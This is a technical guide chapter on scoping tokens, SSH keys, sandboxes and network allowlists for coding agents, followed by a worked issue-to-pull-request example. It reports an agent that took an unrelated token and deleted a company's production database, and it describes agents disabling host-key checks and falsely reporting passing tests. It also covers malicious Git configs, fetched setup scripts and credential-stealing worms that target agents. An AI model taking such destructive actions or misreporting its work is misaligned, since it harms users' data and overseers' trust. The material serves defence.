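```

GitHub uses the same two lines in an example workflow that opens an issue. They let the workflow token write to issues but not to code, pull requests or anything else in the repository.

If Ana instead pastes in a classic token with the `repo` scope, the agent can still label issues. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, it also gains:

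- read and write access to the code in all her repositories, including private ones
- control over collaborators and invitations, so it could let other people in
- control over webhooks, which send data about a repository's activity to an outside address
- control over projects and team memberships in her organisations, as far as Ana's own rights go

Deleting a repository requires a separate scope, `delete_repo`, and adding or editing most workflow files requires another. But a token that can write code can still overwrite or delete branches without either scope.

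An agent with even the narrow token could close every issue in the project, because GitHub has no permission for labelling alone. A tighter limit requires a filter that checks each request.

The agent that fixes the leap-year bug needs write access to code and pull requests. GitHub provides a ready-made link for creating a token with this access, but the link also includes permission to edit workflow files. The token's suggested description includes an instruction to remove this permission if it isn't needed, and Ana doesn't need it for a bug fix.

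### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an agent used an over-broad token to delete the production data of PocketOS, a customer of the cloud hosting company Railway. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database entry *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April. PocketOS's founder and Railway have both published accounts.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Crane, reports that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single request to Railway's API, which took nine seconds to delete the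 production database and the backups attached to the same volume. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the next day helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token had access to the whole account, and that the API carried out the deletion immediately. The same deletion in Railway's dashboard could have been undone for 48 hours. Railway later recovered the database and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

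The two accounts disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. These restrictions limit where a token works, but Crane also wanted limits on which operations it permits. If the domains belonged to the production site, even a token restricted to production might have been able to delete the production volume.

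The agent's written instructions already prohibited destructive commands that nobody had asked for. Crane published the agent's later "confession", in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model writes such an explanation after the fact and may just produce a plausible story. The token's permissions are better established, and a person with the same token who made the same wrong guess would have deleted the same data.

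### How an SSH connection starts

Programs send tokens with web requests, but SSH uses a pair of keys, which Ana can create with `ssh-keygen`. The private key stays on her machine, and she can give the public key to anyone. A program with the private key can sign data, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't produce one.

A connection starts in four steps:

1. **Shared secret.** Ana's computer picks a random number x and sends gˣ to the server, which picks y and sends back gʸ. The value g is public, and the arithmetic makes it impractical to work out x from gˣ. Both sides can compute gˣʸ, from which they derive the encryption keys, but an eavesdropper can't.
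2. **Host check.** Both sides compute a hash (a short digest) of the opening messages, the server's public key and the shared secret. The server signs the hash with its private key, known as the host key. Ana's computer checks the signature and compares the server's public key with the one it has on file for that address, in a list called `known_hosts`.
3. **User check.** Ana's computer offers her public key. If the server has that key on its list, her computer signs the hash from the second step together with her user name, and the server checks the signature.
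4. **Request.** Her computer asks for a shell or for one particular command.

Ana's private key never leaves the laptop, and because the hash is different for every connection, a dishonest server can't reuse her signature to log in elsewhere as her.

Agents tend to have trouble with the host check. On a first connection, `ssh` has no host key on file, so it shows the key's fingerprint and prompts for confirmation. An agent on a fresh machine gets this prompt every time, and the quickest way past it is to turn the check off, as many scripts online do. An impostor between the agent and GitHub could then send the agent altered code or receive the private code it pushes, but still wouldn't obtain Ana's private key. It is safer to add GitHub's published host keys to `known_hosts` when setting up the machine. If the connection then fails because the key has changed, the agent should report it to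 a person and leave the old entry in place.

### Carrying Git traffic

An SSH address for Ana's repository looks like `git@github.com:ana/calendar.git`. Everyone logs in as `git`, and GitHub identifies the account from the key. When Ana pushes, her computer sends a request to run `git-receive-pack`, a program on the server that accepts commits. Fetching uses a matching program that sends them. GitHub's SSH service offers little beyond these transfers. According to GitHub's *Using SSH agent forwarding*, connecting without a Git request returns a greeting and a notice that there is no shell access.

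An agent opens pull requests and labels issues through the web API, which requires an HTTPS request with a token in its header. An SSH key can't produce that token, and the API doesn't check SSH signatures. GitHub lists tokens and apps as ways to log in to the API, and SSH keys only for Git. Personal tokens also work for Git, but only over HTTPS. An agent with just an SSH key can therefore push a branch, but someone else has to open the pull request.

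An agent with an SSH key that allows pushing may still be able to use the API indirectly, by adding a workflow file. The runner that executes the workflow receives a token that works on the API, within the limits of the repository's settings.

For an agent that only needs to fetch code, a read-only deploy key is a better choice than Ana's own key, because it gives access to only one repository. GitHub compares a deploy key with write access to an organisation member with admin access, so a branch rule that exempts administrators may exempt the key too. An agent that works on five repositories needs five deploy keys, because GitHub doesn't allow the same key on more than one repository.

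### Logging in to another machine

SSH was made for running commands on other computers. With `ssh build-box 'cd calendar && pytest'`, an agent on Ana's laptop can run the tests on a faster machine and read the output as if they had run locally. The agent can also run on the remote machine while Ana follows its work from her laptop.

Claude Desktop supports the second arrangement. Anthropic's *SSH remote sessions* explains that the program connects to the host, installs the Claude Code engine there and keeps only the interface on the user's device, so the code can stay on a development server. The session's credential for querying the model goes to the remote host, so in the edition for third-party deployments, the feature is off until someone lists the permitted hosts.

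Docker's *Connect Claude Desktop to a sandbox* shows how to use the same feature to run the agent in an isolated environment. Docker warns that Anthropic credentials enter the sandbox, which weakens the isolation. Railway offers cloud machines for this purpose and reminds users to clone their repository first, because it isn't copied from their computer automatically.

Working remotely keeps the agent away from the files on Ana's laptop. It doesn't necessarily keep the agent away from her keys.

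### What agent forwarding exposes

The "agent" in agent forwarding is `ssh-agent`, a program unrelated to language models. It holds Ana's private keys in memory and signs login requests, so she doesn't have to type her passphrase each time. With forwarding on, a program on the remote machine can send a signing request through the SSH connection to Ana's laptop, where `ssh-agent` signs it. This lets her push to GitHub from the remote machine without storing a key on it.

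The remote machine never receives Ana's private keys, but it can use them while the connection is open. A coding agent on that machine, or anyone with administrator rights there, could push to any repository she can write to and log in to any other server that accepts her keys. GitHub warns users not to turn on forwarding for all hosts.

SSH agent forwarding is usually a poor choice for a coding agent. A deploy key on the remote machine gives the agent the access it needs to one repository. If Ana has to use forwarding, she can load her key with `ssh-add -c`, which makes `ssh-agent` prompt her to confirm each signature. That works for an occasional push but not for an agent running overnight.

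### Keys that run one command, and keys that expire

On a server that Ana controls, the file `authorized_keys` lists the public keys that may log in, and each line can include restrictions:

```
restrict,command="/usr/local/bin/show-build-log" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... calendar-agent
```

The server runs only `show-build-log`, whatever command the agent sends. The `restrict` option turns off features such as forwarding and interactive terminals. The server still passes the agent's original command to `show-build-log` as text, so if the program executed that text, the agent could run other commands.

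The restriction is also weak if the permitted command runs the project's tests, because the agent can edit those tests to do anything the remote account can do. A command that shows a log or restarts a service is much safer.

Ordinary SSH keys work until someone removes them. An SSH certificate expires by itself. It consists of a public key and a signed statement of which login names the key is good for and between which times. The organisation keeps a signing key and configures its servers to trust certificates made with it. When a job starts, the agent's machine creates a new key pair and sends the public key to a signing service. The service checks that the request comes from a real job and issues a certificate, for example with this command:

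```
ssh-keygen -s ca_key -I calendar-job-812 -n tester -V +30m agent_key.pub
```

Here `-s` selects the signing key, `-I` sets a name that appears in the server's log, `-n` gives the login name and `-V` sets a lifetime of 30 minutes. The servers then refuse new logins with that key, though sessions already open continue. The service can also add a forced command like the one above.

With SSH certificates, as with a GitHub App, the agent gets a credential that expires, and the long-lived secret stays elsewhere. The signing key needs the most protection, since whoever has it can create a login for any account that accepts its certificates. For two or three servers, this is probably more work than it saves. An organisation with many short-lived machines can also sign their host keys, so that an agent that trusts the signing key doesn't have to confirm each new machine's fingerprint.

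### What goes wrong in remote sessions

Most scaffolding waits for a command to finish, so a command that needs input nobody provides will hang until the scaffolding's time limit. For example, `ssh` may prompt for a passphrase, `sudo` may prompt for a password, and `git rebase -i` opens a text editor. The model may get no output that explains the delay. The options `ssh -o BatchMode=yes` and `sudo -n` make `ssh` and `sudo` fail immediately instead, with an error message the model can act on.

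Agents also lose track of state between commands, because each `ssh build-box '...'` starts a new shell in the home directory, without the variables or Python environment that an earlier command set up. If the agent runs `cd calendar` in one call and `rm -rf build` in the next, the second command deletes a `build` folder in the home directory, if there is one. Writing `cd calendar && rm -rf build` in one call prevents this, because the deletion runs only if `cd` succeeds. The new shell may also skip some of the start-up files that an interactive login reads, so a program that works for Ana can be "not found" for the agent.

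Long jobs can outlast the SSH connection. `ssh` returns the exit code of the remote command, or 255 if `ssh` itself fails. After a dropped connection, this code doesn't show whether the job stopped, finished or is still running. Rerunning a test suite is harmless, but rerunning a release job could publish the release twice. A long job should run under a program such as `tmux`, which keeps it going after a disconnection, and should write its output and exit code to a file. The agent can then reconnect and read the file before deciding whether to run the job again.

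## Choosing the machine, the network and the code it may run

A token with narrow permissions limits what an agent can do on GitHub, but it doesn't protect the other files and logins on the agent's machine or stop a program from sending them elsewhere. Those risks depend on where the agent runs, which addresses it can contact and whose code it executes.

### What a mistake can reach, and what remains afterwards

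Ana can run her agent on her laptop, either directly or in a sandbox that limits the files, processes and network addresses the agent can reach. She can also run it on one of GitHub's runners, a runner of her own, or a cloud machine from the agent's vendor.

| Where the agent runs | What a mistake can reach | What remains on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop, no sandbox | Every file, login and network address open to the user | Everything the agent changed, installed or left running |
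| Laptop, in a sandbox | The project folder and whatever else the sandbox allows | Changes to the folders it could write to |
| GitHub's runner | The job's code, token and secrets, and normally the whole internet | Nothing, because GitHub deletes the machine |
| The project's own runner | The same, plus the internal network around it | Everything, unless the owner resets the machine after each job |
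| Vendor's cloud machine | The repository, any credentials the user added, and the addresses the vendor allows | Depends on the vendor |

These categories overlap because Copilot cloud agent normally uses a GitHub runner as its cloud machine. GitHub destroys that machine after each session. It recommends temporary runners to organisations that supply their own. Deleting the machine doesn't remove anything that has already left it, such as a pushed branch, a published package or a leaked password. Workflows can also save a cache of downloaded files, which later jobs load.

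An agent on a machine that stays up can gain access to a user's credentials after it has started. *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (2026) describes an agent in a `tmux` session on a remote machine. When the user connects with VS Code, the editor makes their laptop's Git login available on that machine. The login disappears when they disconnect, but the agent keeps running and regains access every time they reconnect. Forwarded SSH keys and cloud logins carry the same risk. Running the agent under a separate user account on the remote machine should prevent this.

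### How a sandbox works

To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A local sandbox makes the kernel refuse some of these requests. The same limits apply to every program that a sandboxed program starts, so an agent can't get around them by writing a script and running it.

*GitHub Copilot Sandboxing* lists the tools that Copilot's command-line agent uses for this, including Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Bubblewrap gives a program its own view of the file system that contains only the folders on a list. Ana could make the `calendar` folder writable and the system's programs read-only, and leave out her SSH keys so that the agent could not find them. Bubblewrap can also hide Ana's other running programs and remove the network connection. Seatbelt leaves the file system in view and checks each request against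 a set of rules.

A container works much like Bubblewrap and shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder. GitHub's standard runners are virtual machines.

The project folder contains `.git`, where Git keeps its history, its settings and small scripts called hooks. Git runs hooks automatically, and some settings specify other programs for it to run. If a sandboxed agent can edit the settings or hooks, it can add a command that runs outside the sandbox the next time Ana uses Git herself. A good sandbox makes the settings and hooks read-only but lets the agent write to the rest of `.git`, so that it can still commit.

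A sandbox has no effect on programs that start outside it. Copilot's local sandbox covers shell commands, built-in searches and local MCP servers, according to *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*. The scaffolding typically stays outside because it has to communicate with the model and the user. Copilot also has a cloud sandbox, which moves the whole session to a temporary Linux machine.

### How an allowlist works

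To enforce an allowlist, the sandbox usually blocks every connection except the one to a proxy, which forwards requests to destinations on the list and refuses the rest. Without the block, a program could bypass the proxy by connecting directly. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes a similar arrangement for the platform's agent workflows, in which a firewall wraps Copilot's command-line program and restricts it to a list of domains.

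With HTTPS, the proxy can normally read only the host name, such as `pypi.org`, because the rest of the address, the type of request and the content are encrypted. To allow only one part of a site, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic by presenting its own certificate in place of the site's. Programs in the sandbox must be set up to trust that certificate, and some reject it.

Name lookups need blocking too. Before connecting to a host, a program looks up the host's numerical address, and the query can reach a server run by the domain's owner. The name can carry a few characters of data out, and the answer can carry a few back, even if the sandbox blocks every other connection. Allowing only the proxy to look up names prevents this.

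### The firewall around Copilot cloud agent

According to GitHub, the firewall always allows the hosts that Copilot needs for its work on GitHub. A recommended allowlist, on by default like the firewall itself, adds these:

- package repositories for common operating systems
- container registries such as Docker Hub
- package registries for twelve programming languages
- certificate authorities
- the servers from which a browser-testing tool downloads its browsers

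This is a long list. GitHub names 17 hosts for JavaScript alone.

Suppose one of the calendar program's tests downloads public holidays from `holidays.example.org`. The firewall blocks the request, and a warning appears in the description of the new pull request, or in a comment if the pull request already exists. The warning shows the blocked address and the command that requested it, so Ana can trace the request to the test suite. She can then allow the whole domain, including its subdomains, or only a URL such as `https://holidays.example.org/2028/` and the pages under it. Allowing only the URL is better on a site where strangers can also post files.

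Until April 2026, administrators set up the firewall separately in each repository. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* announced controls for a whole organisation. Its owners can now do the following:

- turn the firewall on or off everywhere
- turn the recommended allowlist on or off everywhere
- add addresses for all repositories
- stop repositories from adding their own

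By default, the administrator of a repository can switch its firewall off. A repository's list can also allow more than the organisation's, because GitHub combines the two lists unless the organisation's owners forbid additions.

GitHub lists three limitations of the firewall. It covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, not MCP servers or the setup steps that prepare the machine. It works only inside GitHub Actions, the system that runs workflows. Sophisticated attacks may also bypass it. GitHub warns against treating it as a comprehensive security solution.

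Setup steps can contact any address, so a project can install all its packages during setup and then turn off the recommended allowlist, leaving the agent with very little network access. But packages can run code while they install, and that code can also contact any address.

### Data can leave through an allowed host

An allowlist restricts where a request goes, but usually not what it contains. Any allowed host that accepts uploads can therefore receive stolen data.

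GitHub is the hardest such host to block, because the agent has to deliver its work there. If Ana's repository is public, anyone can read a password that the agent commits by mistake. If it is private, a thief needs another place on GitHub that the agent can write to and the thief can read. Limiting the agent's token to one repository is not enough to prevent the theft, because hostile code can include a token for the thief's own account, and a filter that checks only host names allows requests made with either token.

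Package registries have the same weakness. The security company PromptArmor notes that people often allow npm, the main JavaScript registry, so that agents can install packages. It warns that npm accepts content from users. Anyone can open an account and publish a package, and uploads go to the same host as downloads. PyPI, the Python registry, takes uploads at a separate address, `upload.pypi.org`, but a rule that allows `pypi.org` and its subdomains would allow that address too.

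Removing the registries from the list closes this route, but the agent then can't add or update packages. GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide*, written for workflows that run agents, includes a sample log with three blocked requests to npm and two to PyPI, each with a suggestion to reopen the registry. The guide also gives a one-line setting that blocks every connection except the one to the model. That would suit an agent fixing a date bug with all its packages installed, but not one upgrading a library.

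A proxy that decrypts traffic could allow downloads and refuse uploads, but it needs rules for each service. Allowing only GET requests, the usual type for downloads, would be too crude because Git also uses POST requests to fetch code over HTTPS. A company can instead run an internal registry that holds approved packages and takes no uploads from agents. This is probably the best compromise for a large organisation, though someone has to maintain the registry and agents have to wait for new versions.

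A proxy that holds the agent's narrow token can also strip any other credential from requests to GitHub, so that the token's limits apply to everything the agent writes there. A separate job can instead do the writing, as in GitHub Agentic Workflows, so that the agent never has write access.

### Repository settings that run a command

When an agent starts in a folder, the scaffolding often runs `git status` or a similar command to find the current branch and any changed files. In September 2026, the company Manifold Security showed that this could be enough to run an attacker's program.

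The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes eight flaws that Manifold found in seven command-line agents. Git's performance setting `core.fsmonitor` can specify a program that helps Git find changed files. Git reads this setting from the repository's `.git/config` file and runs the program whenever it checks for changes. Whoever prepared the repository could therefore choose a command that ran with all the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt.

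When opening a new folder, many agents prompt the user to say whether they trust it. In several of these agents, the command ran before the user's answer could stop it.

| Agent | When the command ran | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | One route fixed by version 2.1.196, another open in 2.1.252 |
| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Open |
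| Qwen Code | Before the user logged in | Open |
| Grok Build | At the first keystroke | Open |
| goose | At the start of its review command, before any contact with a model | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Codex CLI | Without an approval prompt | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Cursor | Without an approval prompt | Fixed |

An ordinary `git clone` is safe from this attack, because Git writes a new settings file for the copy. The danger comes from repositories that arrive as files with `.git` included, for example in a zip archive, on a shared drive or on a USB stick. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) gives the examples of a client's code sent for review, a contractor's handover and a job applicant's coding exercise. As of 9 September, Heaton had found no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws.

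VS Code and the JetBrains editors had already closed similar holes in their trust prompts, in versions 1.63.1 and 2021.3.1. Anthropic changed Claude Code in November 2025 so that it no longer ran `git status` before the user answered the prompt. In April 2026, the security company Sonar reported that a related problem remained. Manifold then found that a version from 25 June had the old start-up behaviour again. A fix of this kind needs an automatic test that fails if a later change undoes it.

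The vendors responded unevenly. OpenAI published three vulnerability records for Codex and credited three unrelated research groups. paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, notes that five of Manifold's eight reports were duplicates of earlier ones. Attackers could probably find these flaws too, because so many people found them independently. Cursor had handled another Manifold report a few weeks earlier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, that flaw worked even with a cloned repository and with the sandbox switched on. Cursor fixed the early execution within three days, but it closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory, so users of older versions were not told to update.

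Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* passes on Manifold's advice that users read `.git/config` before starting an agent in a repository they received as files, and treat any setting that names a program as able to run it. Manifold advises agent makers to override such settings whenever their software calls Git in the background. Heaton also recommends turning off `core.fsmonitor` in the user's global Git settings, but this gives no protection because a repository's own settings take priority over the global ones. Manifold's override works because the agent passes it on Git's command line, which takes priority over both.

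Fixing the order of events does not settle what a user agrees to at the trust prompt. Datadog Security Labs found that a trusted project's settings could run code as soon as the project opened, before the user typed anything. In Claude Code, for example, a settings file in the project can define environment variables for the programs that the agent starts, including Git. The settings file is an ordinary file in the repository, so cloning copies it. Accepting the prompt for a stranger's project is about as risky as running a program the stranger wrote.

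### A setup script that fetches its instructions

An agent can run hostile code that wasn't in the repository when somebody inspected it. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, in which Claude Code was asked to get a newly cloned project running. The project's package stopped with an error message that named a setup command, and the agent ran it, as most programmers would. The setup script then looked up a record on a domain that the attacker controlled and executed the text it got back. This opened a connection that let the attacker type commands under the developer's account and read every key in the environment. The terminal showed only two routine lines.

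The attacker could change the fetched text at any time without touching the repository. But the script did contain a line that executed whatever the lookup returned, and a careful reviewer would question it, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they conclude that code review and scanners couldn't detect the attack. They report a single demonstration, which doesn't show how often Claude Code would behave this way.

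They recommend that agents show users what a setup command will run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch. That would help users who read what they approve, but a sandbox with an allowlist works whether or not they read it. It would have blocked the connection to the attacker's machine. If it had also blocked name lookups, the script would never have received its instructions.

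### Packages that steal credentials and spread

Nearly every project also relies on packages that other people wrote. When an agent installs a package from npm, the package and all of its dependencies can run their own scripts. Attackers have used this to build worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves.

Microsoft (2026) analysed Miasma, which infected 32 of Red Hat's npm packages in mid-2026. The attackers got into the system that builds and publishes the packages and released the infected versions through its normal workflow. The infected versions therefore had genuine signatures showing where they came from, which would have passed a check. Three of the packages have names ending in `-mcp`, so they are probably tool servers for agents.

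On a developer's computer, Miasma collected SSH keys, command-line logins and browser data. On a runner, it read secrets from the memory of the runner's software, bypassing the masking that hides them in logs. It also looked for Anthropic keys, including in Claude's settings file, and tested whether they worked.

Miasma then created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and committed the stolen credentials to it. It spread by publishing infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained. Both steps used services that a typical agent's allowlist permits. The worm also contained a function for sending data to the address of Anthropic's API, which Claude agents normally have to contact, but this function was switched off in the version Microsoft examined. An allowlist alone would have been a poor defence against Miasma, and keeping valuable credentials off the machine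 would have worked much better.

In June, the Miasma worm reached Microsoft's code. Constantin (2026), in *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*, reports that GitHub disabled 73 repositories in four of the company's organisations. This time the worm had planted files that ran when a developer opened the code in a tool such as Claude Code or Cursor, so nobody had to install a package. On 9 June, somebody published what they said was the worm's complete code. Dataminr, a company that tracks security threats, counted 15 coding agents among the worm's targets.

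GitHub cancelled all npm tokens that could publish without a second login step, and npm added protections to Red Hat's packages. Microsoft restored its repositories after a review and notified a small number of customers, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*.

Microsoft advises projects to fix the exact versions of their packages and to install with npm's `--ignore-scripts` option. The option can break a build, because some packages can't finish installing without their scripts, and it doesn't stop malicious code that runs later, when the tests load the package. Anyone who has installed an infected version should replace every credential on the machine and look for unfamiliar public repositories in their GitHub account. Miasma plants a decoy token, and revoking it can trigger the deletion of the user's home directory, so it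 makes sense to shut down the infected computer first and then revoke tokens from another one.

Other worms have followed. In August, the ChainDrop worm infected more than 400 npm packages (Muncaster, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, 2026). The two billion monthly installs in the title are the packages' usual traffic, not the number of infections. *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that another worm, Shai-Hulud, now searches 469 places for credentials, including the settings of AI tools. In October, Shai-Hulud was found in the npm package tensorlake (The Hacker News, *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm*, 2026).

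### Why a better model doesn't remove these flaws

In goose, the attacker's command ran before the scaffolding contacted a model, so no model could have refused it. The Hacker News quoted Manifold as saying that "the vulnerability is not in the model, or in anything new". A package's install script also runs without the model reading it.

Similar faults occur elsewhere in the software around models. *Takedown* (2025) analysed eight coding agents, identified 15 security issues and used them to run arbitrary commands in five of the agents. In 2026, the company BeyondTrust found that a specially chosen branch name could expose the GitHub token inside an agent's cloud container, according to Expert Insights' *AI Coding Agents Can Be Tricked Into Leaking Your GitHub Tokens* (2026). This was a command injection, in which software treats part of a text as a command. Programmers have known for decades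 how to prevent such errors, and the fix belongs in the code that handles the branch name.

A better model would help in some of these cases. In 0DIN's demonstration, the model ran the setup command, but a more careful one might have read the script first and stopped. It might also notice an unfamiliar package before installing it. But it can't inspect text that a script will fetch later, or recognise an infected release of a previously safe package.

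For her own calendar program, Ana can reasonably use a local sandbox that hides her keys and logins. A stranger's project needs more separation, so she should clone it onto a temporary machine and run the whole agent there, including its scaffolding, with a network allowlist and a token limited to that repository. Before relying on the allowlist, she should test it by requesting an address that isn't on it, because people sometimes connect test environments to the internet by mistake.

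## Taking a task from issue to pull request

Suppose Ana assigns issue 41, the missing leap day, to an agent with a shell, `git`, `gh` and a token limited to the `calendar` repository. The bug and the outputs below are invented, but the commands are real.

### Reading the issue and the code

The agent starts with the issue and its comments:

```
gh issue view 41 --json title,body,comments
```

A user complains that the calendar skips 29 February 2028, and Ana has commented that it used to work. Reading the issue changes nothing on GitHub or in the repository, so only the session log records what the agent read. If the agent misunderstands the issue, no error appears, and the mistake only shows up later in a well-made fix for the wrong problem.

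Next, the agent searches the code and its history:

```
git grep -n "month_length"
git log --oneline -S "is_leap" -- src/dates.py
```

The first command lists every line that mentions `month_length`, the function that returns the number of days in a month. There are matches in `dates.py` and `weeks.py`. The second finds commits that added or removed `is_leap`, a check for leap years. A commit from last year, "Simplify month lengths", removed the check from `dates.py`, which probably caused the bug.

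The history search can also fail without an error. By default, GitHub's standard step for fetching code onto a runner downloads only the newest commit. The search then finds nothing, and the agent may conclude that the program never handled leap years. Running `git fetch --unshallow` downloads the rest of the history.

### A test that fails first

The agent creates a branch with `git switch -c leap-year` and adds a test:

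```
def test_leap_day():
    assert next_day(date(2028, 2, 28)) == date(2028, 2, 29)
```

The agent then runs `pytest tests/test_dates.py`. Eleven tests pass, and the new one fails because the program returned 1 March. The agent has reproduced the bug. If it had written the test after the fix, a pass would be weaker evidence, because the test might never run the faulty code. The agent also needs to check the error message, since a misspelled function name would make the test fail too.

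### Editing and committing

The agent imports `is_leap` into `dates.py` again and adds two lines:

```
 def month_length(year, month):
+    if month == 2 and is_leap(year):
+        return 29
     return LENGTHS[month - 1]
```

All twelve date tests now pass. So far the edit exists only in the working folder, where `git diff` displays it, and it would disappear along with a temporary machine. The agent saves it as a commit:

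```
git add src/dates.py tests/test_dates.py
git commit -m "Fix leap-year dates"
```

Listing the two files in `git add` keeps everything else out of the commit. With `git add -A`, the agent would also include any log, download or password file that Git isn't set to ignore. Some projects have a hook that runs checks before each commit and blocks it if they fail. An agent can skip the hook with `--no-verify`, so the project should repeat those checks on a runner.

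### Pushing and opening the pull request

The agent sends the branch to GitHub with `git push -u origin leap-year` and opens pull request 57 with `gh pr create`. These are the first steps other people can see. A useful description names the commit that caused the bug and lists the tests the agent actually ran. The line "Closes #41" links the pull request to the issue and closes the issue when somebody merges the fix.

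If someone else has pushed new commits to the same branch, Git rejects the agent's push. The agent should fetch those commits and combine them with its own. Pushing with `--force` would also work, but it would remove the other person's commits from the branch.

### Checks, comments and revisions

The project's workflow now runs the full set of tests, and the agent reads the results:

```
gh pr checks 57 --watch
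gh run view 9123 --log-failed
```

The first command waits for the checks to finish and lists them. One has failed, so the agent uses the second command to print the log of the failed step in that workflow run. A test expected week 9 for 5 March 2028 and got week 10. `weeks.py` had been adding the missing leap day itself, so the program now counts 29 February twice. The agent could have caught this earlier, because its first search listed `weeks.py`, and running `pytest` without a file name would have included the week tests. The agent removes the extra day, runs all the tests, commits and pushes. The push updates the pull request and starts the checks again.

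An empty list of checks does not mean success. If the agent pushed with the workflow token, for example, the tests never started.

Ben then comments on one of the changed lines. He wants to know whether the fix handles 2100, which is divisible by four but is not a leap year. GitHub stores comments on particular lines separately from the general discussion, so the agent needs another request to find his:

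```
gh api repos/ana/calendar/pulls/57/comments
```

An agent that reads only the general discussion may report that it has dealt with every comment without having seen Ben's. In this example, the agent adds a test for 2100, which passes, and pushes a third commit. Ben and Ana then decide whether to merge.

Copilot cloud agent follows similar steps. According to GitHub, it also scans its new code for security vulnerabilities, leaked secrets and packages with known flaws, and tries to fix what it finds.

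### False reports of success

If the agent had reported "all tests pass" after its first edit, it would have been wrong, because the twelve date tests passed but other tests in the project failed. Shortening the output with `pytest | tail -5` can also lead to a false report, because the shell normally returns the exit code of `tail`, which signals success even when tests fail. The same can happen if an agent marks a failing test as skipped or changes the expected date to match the code's incorrect output.

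Ben should therefore rely on the runner's result for the latest commit, not the agent's summary. He can use `git diff main...leap-year -- tests` to see whether the agent removed or weakened any tests. He can also run the new test against the old code, where it should fail.

### Which issues to hand over

GitHub recommends giving its agent a clear description of the problem, complete criteria for a good solution, and hints about which files to change. Ana could write that `next_day` returns 1 March for 28 February 2028, that the fix needs tests for 2028 and 2100, and that month lengths are in `src/dates.py`. An agent can check its progress against these details, which a request like "Make the calendar nicer" lacks.

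GitHub's engineers often give the company's own agent chores they don't want to do themselves. In one pull request, it corrected 161 typos across 100 files. GitHub says engineers also frequently assign it to remove old feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off).

Results from a large project support this choice of tasks. Over ten months, the team behind Microsoft's .NET programming platform used Copilot's agent to open 878 pull requests in its `dotnet/runtime` repository. The team merged 535 of them (61%), adding more than 95,000 lines and removing 31,000. A summary by daily.dev gives a success rate of 67.9%, which would be consistent with the team excluding about 90 pull requests that were still open. Cleanup and removal tasks had the highest success rate, at 84.7%, and performance improvements had the lowest, at 54.5%.

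The agent's success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% after the team wrote proper setup instructions for it. Better models may account for some of the gain, since the comparison is over time. But instructions on how to build and test the project take little effort to write, and an agent that can't run the tests has no good way to check its changes. Tests made up 65.7% of the lines the agent added, and the team warns that such tests may treat incorrect behaviour as required.

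### What happens to agents' pull requests

Much of the research on agent pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues first described in 2025. It covers pull requests opened by six coding agents, and *VeeReview* (2026) puts the total at 932,791, from 116,211 repositories. Early results are now mostly of historical interest because newer models have overtaken the ones studied.

Li and colleagues found that projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's in the same popular repositories. The people who use agents may differ from those who don't, which weakens this comparison. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that attributes of the submitter were the strongest predictors of merging for both people's and agents' pull requests. Differences in merge rate between agents may therefore partly reflect differences between their users.

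Watanabe and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing pull requests from the same developers in the same projects. Those made with Claude Code were still merged less often, according to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). This is better evidence of a real difference, although developers may give agents different tasks from those they do themselves.

The sample of agents is also uneven. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests, and only eight came from Claude Code, whose work shows up mostly in commits.

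#### Why projects reject them

Abujadallah and colleagues found that 46.41% of bug fixes by agents in AIDev were rejected. They sorted a random sample of 306 unmerged fixes by hand into 14 reasons for rejection, including problems with the fix itself, its relevance and the agent's provider. Ehsani and colleagues also labelled rejections by hand and found that the most common causes were reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests.

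*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* also inspected 353 rejected pull requests and divided them by cause:

| Cause | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's change failed, according to tests or reviewers | 126 | 35.7% |
| Duplicates, inactivity or other process reasons | 110 | 31.2% |
| Unknown, often because the project closed it without comment | 117 | 33.1% |

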